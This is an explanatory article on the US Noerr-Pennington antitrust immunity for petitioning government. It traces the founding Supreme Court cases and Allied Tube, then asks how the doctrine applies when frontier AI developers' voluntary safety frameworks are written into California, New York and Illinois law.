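# Noerr-Pennington immunity when industry AI safety standards are written into law

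## What does US antitrust law let companies ask of government?

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, also called petitioning immunity, genuine efforts to influence government action do not violate US antitrust law, whatever the competitive motive behind them. Competitors may jointly ask for a statute, a regulation or a veto, even if they want it because it will damage a rival. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s, one about railroads and truckers and the other about coal. It now bears on artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, write safety rules for themselves and then ask governments to make similar rules binding. Such rules add little cost for a large developer that already follows them but may be very expensive for a newcomer.

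### The Sherman Act and who enforces it

Federal antitrust law begins with the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 (*15 USC 1*) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". Taken literally, that would forbid much ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, points out in its guide to these laws that even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has therefore read the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) describes the two ways a restraint can be unreasonable.

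The per se rule automatically condemns a small group of agreements because they "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Typically only agreements between competitors qualify. The FTC lists plain arrangements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. Once a plaintiff proves one of these, the defendants may not argue that its benefits justify it.

Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, examining market power and the restraint's actual effect on competition. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. If the defendant then shows a procompetitive rationale, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably have achieved the same benefit. Suppose rival manufacturers agree to sell only products that pass a common test, and a court applies the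 rule of reason. A firm shut out by the test would try to prove that prices rose or output fell. The manufacturers might answer that the test gives buyers information they could not get themselves, and the firm might reply that a published label would have given buyers the same information without keeping any product off the market.

The plaintiff's first step can be hard. In *American Express*, the federal government and several states convinced the judge in a seven-week trial that the card company's contracts had raised the fees merchants paid. But they lost in the Supreme Court because they had not shown that the contracts raised the price of the whole transaction, counting cardholders as well as merchants, or otherwise stifled competition.

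Section 1 of the Act applies only to agreements, while Section 2 covers monopolisation, including by a single firm. The truckers and the coal company in the two founding cases relied on both sections. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) explains that the Department of Justice, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs bring antitrust cases. Violations can be crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only for clear and intentional offences such as price fixing.

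Both founding cases arose from private claims for damages. Section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914 lets "any person" whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation sue for three times the loss, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. Courts have limited who can use this right. A customer who wants damages must have bought directly from the violator. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this rule in *Apple Inc. v. Pepper* (2019). If manufacturer A sells to retailer B, and B sells to consumer C, then B may sue A and C may sue B, but C may not sue A. The plaintiff's loss must also flow from whatever made the defendant's conduct unlawful, according to the summary of *Brunswick*, a merger case, in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*. That requirement is a serious obstacle for a company whose real complaint is about a statute.

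### Railroads, truckers and the Fair Truck Bill

The first founding case is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (*Noerr*), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961. After the Second World War, the eastern railroads and the trucking companies competed for long-distance heavy freight. Twenty-four railroads and an association of their presidents hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign for lower truck weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement against overloading. Much of the material appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups, but Byoir had largely written it and the railroads had paid for it. In Pennsylvania, the railroads persuaded the governor to veto the "Fair Truck Bill", which would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

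Forty-one Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued the railroads. The trial court found that the railroads' only purpose in lobbying was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and that the campaign deceived officials about who was speaking. It did not find any particular statement false, but concluded that the railroads had taken a "dramatic fragment of truth" and repeated it until it misled. The operators had stipulated that their only loss was business lost because of the veto. The court awarded them nominal damages for that loss because it accepted that a valid official act could not support a claim. It awarded their association substantial damages and an injunction so broad that it barred the railroads from any publicity against truckers.

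The truckers had used the same methods. They had arranged for people in other industries to lobby legislators for them without revealing who had asked them to. The trial court excused this as self-defence.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against the railroads. Justice Hugo Black began by saying, as the lower courts had agreed, that a restraint on trade resulting from valid government action does not violate the Sherman Act. He then distinguished joint lobbying from the agreements that section 1 normally condemns. Members of a price-fixing ring or a boycott give up their own freedom to trade or help take away someone else's. Companies that lobby together do neither, because the legislature or the executive still makes the decision. Black saw this difference as a reason not to treat joint lobbying as a restraint of trade, though perhaps not a conclusive one, and he added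 two more. First, representative government depends on people being free to tell officials what they want, and the Sherman Act should regulate business, not politics. Second, applying the Act to lobbying would raise constitutional questions about the right of petition, and the Court would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to invade that right.

Black then addressed the features of the campaign that had troubled the lower courts. He thought the wish to destroy a competitor made no difference, because people with something to gain supply much of the information on which governments act, and a rule that silenced them would remove the right to petition where it matters most. He agreed that the disguised publicity fell well short of ordinary ethical standards, but held this irrelevant because the Act prohibits restraints of trade and does not regulate political conduct. He treated the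 truckers' loss of goodwill with their customers as an incidental effect of a campaign aimed at lawmakers, since almost any public campaign for legislation will hurt the people it is directed against, and the campaigners may well welcome that harm.

Black based this last step on the record, noting that the trial court had made no specific finding that the railroads tried directly to persuade anyone not to deal with the truckers, and that all the evidence concerned laws and their enforcement. The case would have been different if the railroads had also pressed shippers to drop the truckers. The holding applies to the campaign only "insofar as" it sought government action. Black also left open the possibility that a campaign could be a "mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business, which is the origin of the sham exception. The dispute over truck weights continued in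 the legislature, where he thought it belonged, and Pennsylvania passed a new law raising the limits while the lawsuit was pending.

### Coal wages, agreed in private and sought from Washington

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965) was a harder test of the principle because the lobbying was only one part of an alleged conspiracy. Trustees of the mine workers' welfare fund had sued a small coal company, Phillips Brothers, for about $55,000 in royalties. Phillips responded with an antitrust claim, alleging that the union and the large coal operators had decided to solve the industry's overproduction by getting rid of the smaller companies. Under the alleged plan, the union would stop resisting mechanisation, which the large operators wanted, and would demand the same rising wages from every mine, mechanised or not.

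As part of the plan, the union and the large operators together persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity producer. The wage was much higher than in other industries and made it hard for small mines to compete for the TVA's long-term contracts. The two groups also urged the TVA to buy less on the spot market, where the wage order did not cover a substantial share of purchases. According to Phillips, four of the larger companies then colluded to cut prices in that market. A jury awarded Phillips $90,000, before trebling.

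Justice Byron White's opinion treats the private and public parts of this scheme differently. A union may settle wages with a group of employers, and may decide by itself to seek the same wages elsewhere, but it loses its antitrust exemption when it agrees with one set of employers to impose a wage scale on their competitors. If Phillips could prove such an agreement, labour law would not protect it. White also objected that the union, by promising the large operators what it would demand from others, gave up its freedom to judge each negotiation on its merits, and this objection held even if there was no plan to ruin anyone.

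The trial judge had told the jury that the approaches to the Secretary and the TVA were lawful unless their purpose was to drive small operators out of business. White held that this instruction was wrong because *Noerr* protects a joint effort to influence officials "regardless of intent or purpose", even when it is part of a larger scheme that violates the Act. Phillips also could not recover for the harm the minimum wage had done to it, because the wage was set by a public official whom nobody accused of joining the conspiracy. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings.

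So the companies could safely ask the Secretary of Labor for a wage that small mines could not pay, but they risked treble damages if they agreed with the union to impose one, even though the alleged motive and the victims were the same. Probably the most useful lesson for AI developers in either case is that lobbying stays protected when an unlawful private agreement accompanies it, but does not make that agreement lawful.

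Two qualifications in White's opinion matter in practice. A judge may still let a jury hear about protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of some other transaction and is not unduly prejudicial, so a company's messages to officials can be used as evidence in a case about something else. The person lobbied must also be an actual government official. White distinguished an earlier case, *Continental Ore*, in which the Canadian government had appointed a wholly owned subsidiary of an alleged conspirator as its wartime purchasing agent. The agent's acts counted as part of the conspiracy because no government official had directed or approved them.

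### Agencies and courts

*Noerr* concerned lawmaking and law enforcement, and *Pennington* concerned executive officials. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to administrative agencies and courts. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that the legislature creates agencies, which act as part of the executive, that courts are also a branch of government, and that the right to petition "extends to all departments of the Government". Competing companies may therefore act together before a regulator or a judge to advance their business interests against other competitors.

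The defendants in that case still failed to get it dismissed. They were trucking companies whose rivals accused them of opposing nearly every application for new operating rights, "with or without probable cause", and of paying for this from a fund to which each contributed monthly in proportion to its income. The complaint also alleged that they told would-be applicants about the programme to discourage them from applying. Douglas said that, if true, this was an attempt to bar competitors from the tribunals and so fell within the sham exception.

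Douglas also distinguished politics from adjudication, which had not been necessary in *Noerr*. Misrepresentations that the law tolerates in politics have no immunity in adjudication, where a tribunal decides a particular dispute on the evidence before it. Agencies both write general rules and decide individual applications. Douglas did not explain how to treat a false statement made to an agency that is writing a general rule, a situation AI companies can expect to face.

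Justice Potter Stewart agreed that the case should go to trial, but accused the majority of retreating from *Noerr*. He saw no difference between influencing a legislature and influencing a court, unless fraud, perjury or bribery was involved. He and the majority agreed that *Noerr* extends to petitions before tribunals, but disagreed about how much misconduct it protects there.

### A reading of the statute, or a constitutional right?

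The immunity has two possible legal bases. The first is a reading of the Sherman Act in which Congress meant to regulate business, not political activity. The second is the First Amendment right to petition the government. In *Noerr*, Black relied mainly on the first and used the second as a reason to read the statute cautiously. He found it unnecessary to decide the railroads' separate First Amendment defence. Eleven years later, Douglas gave both grounds and wrote at length about constitutional rights.

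*The basis of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, a handbook chapter, quotes Daniel Fischel's 1977 complaint that the "principal weakness" of these cases was the Supreme Court's failure to state the basis for the immunity clearly. Lower courts now often describe that basis as constitutional. In *Geomatrix, LLC v. NSF International* (2023), a case about standards for septic systems, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the immunity an antitrust principle "rooted in the First Amendment". It also contrasted *Noerr* with *Allied Tube* (1988), in which makers of steel conduit lost their immunity after recruiting people to vote at a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its standard.

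When a company asks an American legislature for a law, it rarely matters whether its immunity rests on the antitrust statute or on the constitutional right to petition. The distinction matters more if Congress wants to remove the immunity, because it can amend a statute but cannot legislate away a constitutional right. A constitutional right could also be a defence to claims under other laws, such as state rules on unfair competition. But it may not protect lobbying in Brussels, because the right to petition "the government" may not extend to foreign governments.

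A companion rule, state-action immunity, comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). It exempts restraints from federal antitrust law if a state imposes them as sovereign, or if it clearly authorises and actively supervises them.

### From a company's safety rules to law

In AI, a binding rule often starts as one company's policy. A frontier developer publishes a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. If it acted alone, there is no agreement that could violate section 1. Its rivals then adopt similar commitments. They may simply copy what they read, but if they settle on a common text through an industry body and promise one another to follow it, there is an agreement for a court to examine. *Noerr* most clearly protects the next step, in which the companies, separately or together, ask a legislature or an agency to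 require everyone to do roughly what they already do.

Once the government adopts the rule, whether it rewrites the companies' text or keeps it almost unchanged, a smaller developer that cannot afford to comply suffers a loss. *Pennington* blocks damages for loss caused by the law itself. The developer may still have a case if some of the loss comes from what the larger companies had already agreed among themselves, or from customers and insurers who had begun to insist on the private standard before any law required it.

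## How do AI developers' own safety rules get into state law?

California, New York and Illinois have made the largest AI developers' practice of publishing safety frameworks a legal duty. Each state's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and refers to outside standards that may not exist yet. None of the three legislatures set technical limits for AI models. If a rival later complains that one of these rules harmed it, the outcome will depend largely on who made the binding decision. That could be a legislature, an official, the developer itself, or a standard-setting body, which is a private association that writes technical rules and often includes competing firms among its voting members.

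### Voluntary frameworks and a vetoed bill

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The dangerous capabilities they cover include giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Each framework was a set of promises on the company's website. The company could change them when it liked, and no regulator was responsible for checking whether it kept them.

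California's first attempt to legislate went well beyond this practice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and set the auditing standards.

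Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and applied strict standards to them even for basic uses. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a much narrower bill, SB 53, partly on that report. SB 1047 would have had a public board decide how auditors should judge a developer, while SB 53 left nearly all of the substance of the safety rules to the developers.

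### One template in three states

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the bill's findings, the Legislature wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word.

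SB 53's central duty falls on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The act does not set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous or specify what safeguard is good enough, and the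 Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

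The thresholds reduce the number of possible antitrust plaintiffs. A start-up with little revenue needs no framework even if it trains a frontier model. It only has to provide a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents promptly, keep its statements about catastrophic risk honest and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties fall on companies that are already large, so a newcomer is more likely to complain that customers or insurers expect it to meet the big developers' standard anyway.

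New York ended up with nearly the same text, but only after amending its original act. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced much of the original wording with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act omits the annual independent audit that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal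 Preemption Debate* (2025) listed among the original requirements.

New York kept some differences. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act. The office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it can add to developers' duties without another vote of the legislature.

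Illinois became the third state to use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) restored the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to report whether it has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

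| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
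| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### "Industry-consensus best practices"

Private standards can most easily enter these laws through the first of the ten subjects, which requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Illinois uses the same words, and New York's differ only by a hyphen. None of the three acts defines these terms or names a standard or standard-setting body. They also don't specify how many companies must agree to make a consensus, or whether anyone outside the industry must agree.

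The clause literally requires only a description, so a developer could presumably write that it had considered a standard and decided against it. The rest of the act gives the clause more force. Suppose an association of large developers publishes a protocol in 2027 for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. At first the protocol is a private standard with no legal force. But SB 53 does not limit "best practices" to those of 2025, and it requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Once a developer writes the protocol into its framework, it must comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure. If the developer claims to follow the protocol and does not, it may also have made a misleading statement. The protocol thus becomes enforceable against that developer without another vote by the Legislature.

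If a developer leaves the protocol out, the Attorney General might argue that its framework is not a "compliant document" because it ignores an established industry standard. Someone suing for negligence after an accident might also cite the protocol to show what a careful developer does. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, and courts commonly accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care. Neither argument is sure to succeed, but the risk gives a developer a reason to adopt whatever its larger rivals have agreed on, even if it thinks another test is better.

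Standards have less direct influence on SB 53's own definitions. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update terms such as "frontier model" to reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". The Legislature would have to vote for any change, so a new private standard cannot by itself bring more companies under the act.

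All three laws also allow federal documents to replace state rules. In California, a state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer may then follow it instead of the state's reporting rule. A developer that chooses this option and fails to follow the federal document violates state law. New York has a similar provision. In Illinois, a federal document can replace the whole act, but only if it also requires equivalent audits. A federal agency can usually issue guidance without a vote of Congress, so an industry association could draft a text, persuade an agency to publish it as guidance and then ask the states to accept it. If a state agreed, public officials would have approved the text twice, so this case differs considerably from that of the biological-weapons protocol.

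### What the developers asked legislators for

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of registered supporters and opponents of SB 53. In a letter that the committee reproduced, it argued that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. Anthropic wrote that without a law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them, and it welcomed the bill's lighter treatment of smaller companies.

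An antitrust plaintiff could read "a level playing field" as an admission that Anthropic wanted its competitors to bear the same costs it did. Under *Noerr* that motive would not matter, because Anthropic was using the letter to ask a legislature for a law.

Much of the resistance came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. In a joint letter, they asked for lower penalties, at least 60 days to correct a violation and better protection for trade secrets. They also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with a powerful model. So the associations wanted lighter rules that also reached smaller developers. A start-up might find that request more threatening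 than anything in Anthropic's letter, but it is petitioning just as clearly as Anthropic's letter is.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before it passed. The committee reported that, to address the opposition's concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They dropped the annual audits, which would have begun in 2030. The committee had chosen that date to give what its earlier analysis, *SB 53*, called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Another amendment barred cities and counties from setting their own rules on catastrophic risk, which gave developers the uniformity within California that many of them wanted nationally.

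In Illinois the developers took part more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both hired lobbyists in Springfield and joined the private discussions that Moore (2026) describes in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*. In April 2026 OpenAI supported a separate bill, SB 3444, that would shield AI companies from liability for mass-casualty events, while Anthropic opposed it, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Both companies then supported SB 315. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had originally backed a stricter proposal that added duties to protect children from chatbots. Anthropic also supported the House version of that proposal. Edly-Allen attributed her switch to SB 315 to "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations.

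The audit rule attracted the most detailed requests. One critic complained in committee that nothing in the earlier text would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The new text set out who may carry out an audit, what it must examine and how developers can protect confidential information, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The House passed the bill 110 to 0.

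OpenAI saw these state laws as steps towards a national rule. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard in practice. He wanted states to copy a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned that requiring much more than that would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws especially burdensome for start-ups.

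Lehane asked for government-led testing of the most advanced systems and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. He wanted states to leave national security judgements to federal experts. He wrote that federal and state efforts should reinforce each other, and he did not expressly ask Congress to preempt (override) the state laws. But a single national regime like the one he described would probably displace at least some state rules, and SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

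### Who makes the binding decision

A legislature can turn a private standard into law most directly by copying its text into a statute. Legislators then vote on the words themselves, and the law doesn't change if the private standard is later revised. None of the three states did this with a developer's framework. They adopted the general practice of having a framework, and many of the topics frameworks usually cover, but wrote their own requirements. The longest copied passages were taken from one state's law into another's.

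The three states mainly chose a second method: ordering each developer to write and follow its own framework. The legislature decides what subjects the framework must address, but the developer decides what it contains, and no official has to approve it. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General and the courts become involved only if the developer breaks its own rules. If several developers privately settled on the same danger threshold and each wrote it into its framework, the law would bind each of them to that threshold, but they could hardly claim that California had chosen it.

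A statute can also refer to a standard that someone else has written. If it names a particular edition, legislators can read that edition before they vote, so they decide what the law requires. If it refers to the standard as later revised, whoever revises it can change the content of the law after the vote. The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" is open-ended in this way, but its effect is weaker because the developer still chooses whether to bring a given practice into its framework. Under the provisions on federal guidance, by contrast, a federal agency issues the document, a state office designates it, and the developer decides only whether to use it.

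Finally, a legislature can name a private body to judge who complies. In the strongest version, a developer could not release a model without a certificate from that body, so a refusal would keep a competitor off the market. Illinois does not go nearly that far. The developer picks its own auditor, the auditor writes a report, and a bad report does not by itself stop a release or trigger a fine. The Attorney General decides whether to sue, and a court decides whether the developer violated the law. TechNet still objected that the state would be making "private actors" reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without established national standards.

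The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but according to NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association that testified against the bill, there are no recognised standards for auditing the safety of frontier models. Somebody will presumably write some before 2028. If an association of large developers does so, it could favour the testing methods its members already use, or set qualifications that only certain auditing firms can meet. A smaller developer or an excluded auditor might then lose business because of standards the Illinois legislature never voted on.

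## Why did the steel conduit makers lose their immunity?

The leading decision on private standards and petitioning immunity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Steel companies had packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. They claimed immunity because state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. The Court rejected that claim 7–2. The decision matters to AI developers because they also write safety guidance through a private association, and legislators may borrow from that guidance.

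### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association is a private body that publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. In the 1980s it had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and public officials. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia adopted the Code word for word, and another 19 states adopted it with only minor changes. The Code also affected sales where no law required it. Testing laboratories normally would list only products that met the Code, many insurers would cover only buildings that followed it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would use only products that complied with it.

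Electrical conduit is the hollow tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. Almost all of it was steel when Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, began offering a plastic version in 1980. Carlon claimed that its tubing bent more easily, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But scientists had some reason to fear that the plastic, polyvinyl chloride, would burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

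Carlon had asked the Association to approve its product in the 1981 edition of the Code. A technical panel first refused, then changed its mind in December 1979. The decision then went to a simple majority vote at the annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its own sales agents, and they agreed to sign up new members solely to vote against plastic conduit.

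The steel companies recruited 230 people, and Allied alone supplied 155 of them. Allied's recruits included executives, sales agents, staff from two divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies and hand signals told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and few had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Carlon appealed to the Association's board, which concluded that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them, and let the vote stand.

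The safety concern persisted. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, said that Carlon had later asked for an interim amendment and that the directors had refused partly because they still had doubts about fire safety. The 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit, but only in low buildings.

### What the jury and the lower courts decided

Indian Head sued in October 1981 under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Allied admitted that it had conspired with the other steel companies to keep plastic conduit out of the Code and that it stood to gain financially. The jury therefore had to decide whether the conspiracy unreasonably restrained trade, and the judge told jurors to apply the rule of reason.

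The jury found that Allied had broken none of the Association's rules and had acted, at least in part, because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It also found that Carlon had a full and effective appeal from the vote. But it decided that Allied had "subverted" the Association's consensus process, had harmed competition and could have opposed plastic conduit in less restrictive ways. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million. The award covered only marketplace harm, meaning sales that Carlon lost because of the exclusion itself, and not sales lost because governments had adopted the Code.

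The trial judge then set the verdict aside. He ruled that *Noerr* protected Allied because the Association was "akin to a legislature" and, even if it was not, because Allied had used it to influence the legislatures that adopt the Code.

The federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC, disagreed. In October 1986, their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* urged the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse. They argued that *Noerr* protects attempts to persuade the government, and that Allied had conceded the Association was private. Citing *Continental Ore*, they reasoned that if *Noerr* did not cover pressure on a private company that Canada had appointed as its wartime purchasing agent, it could hardly cover pressure on an association that no government had appointed.

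The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission answered the judge's second theory with a case about AT&T, which had filed a tariff with the Federal Communications Commission requiring customers to use a special device if they connected a competitor's equipment. The Second Circuit had refused immunity because AT&T had made the decision in its own boardroom, and filing the result with a regulator did not change that. The two agencies compared the Association's meeting to that boardroom. They added that the Association did not lobby governments to adopt its Code, and could not do much lobbying without risking its tax status as a charity, so Allied could hardly describe its votes as part of a lobbying campaign. They also told the court that Allied "was correct the first time", when it argued in a 1983 case that *Noerr* did not apply to the Association.

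The Second Circuit unanimously reversed the trial judge. By Frankel's account, one of the court's concerns was that if it accepted Allied's theory, it could not say how many legislatures must adopt a code before immunity applied.

### Why a real wish to change the law was not enough

Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, held that immunity depends on the "source, context, and nature" of the restraint. If the source is a valid government act, the people who asked for it are fully immune. Here the source was the Association's own decision to leave plastic out of the Code, because the jury had awarded damages only for the harm that decision caused by itself.

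Brennan first held that the Association was not "quasi-legislative", so lobbying its members did not count as lobbying a legislature. Many legislatures copied the Code, but no government had given the Association any official authority, and some of the people who voted on the Code stood to profit from restraining trade. Scrutinizing associations in which competitors vote is one of the purposes of antitrust law. Brennan noted that members of such associations often have economic reasons to restrain competition and that product standards can do serious harm. A standard can, for example, shut out a rival or deprive buyers of something they want.

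Allied's second argument was better, and Brennan conceded much of it. The company said it was trying to influence state and local law, and that the Association's meeting was the most effective place to do so because governments relied on the Code and lacked the expertise to question it. Brennan agreed that this effort was not a sham, that the Code's independent effect on the market was mainly incidental to it, and that *Noerr* itself had protected an indirect campaign, aimed at the public. But he rejected what he called Allied's "absolutist position" that any joint effort genuinely intended to influence government is immune.

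He gave the example of competitors who agree on a price and want to propose it to the government as the right level for regulated rates or price supports. Under Allied's theory, their price fixing would be immune from antitrust liability because they sincerely hope the government will adopt the price.

The example shows that sincerity is not enough for immunity, but it does not show that packing a meeting is more like fixing a price than like the railroads' publicity campaign. Brennan based that comparison on the context and nature of the conduct. The railroads had campaigned in the open political arena, where people expect partisanship and courts have always been reluctant to regulate. Allied had acted inside a private standard-setting process, which antitrust courts had long policed whether or not governments were likely to adopt the resulting standards. Those courts let competitors write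 standards together only on the understanding that the process will be nonpartisan and benefit competition. Brennan wrote that recruiting voters is a normal part of an election, but that this does not mean companies may recruit financially interested people to set private standards.

Following the Association's rules did not protect Allied either. If it had, an association could protect its members by adopting weak rules. Allied's lawyer conceded that *Noerr* would not apply if the Association had a rule giving steel makers a veto over the Code. Brennan thought an association needs real safeguards against members who want to suppress competition. But he acknowledged that the case was "close to the line" and that his decision depended on its facts.

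### The limits of the holding

Under the majority's narrow rule, a company with an economic interest in a product standard has no *Noerr* immunity if it exercises decision-making authority in formulating that standard for a private association that includes market participants. Even then, the company can be liable only for the effect the standard has "of its own force in the marketplace".

Each of those conditions limits the rule. A fire scientist who votes on the Code but has nothing to sell is not an economically interested party. A manufacturer that sends the Association a test report but has no vote does not exercise decision-making authority. A legislative committee is not a private association of market participants. The rule also does not cover harm caused by a government's adoption of the standard. But Brennan introduced the rule with the words "at least where", so a party that falls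 outside it does not necessarily have immunity.

### Justice White's dissent

Justice Byron White, who had written *Pennington*, dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He thought Allied had a stronger claim to immunity than the railroads. The railroads had tried to move public opinion, hoping officials would notice, while Allied had tried to change a text that most states were almost certain to enact. If legislatures wrote codes from scratch, steel companies could testify together against plastic with complete immunity, whatever their motives. White saw no reason for them to lose that protection just because legislatures rely on private experts.

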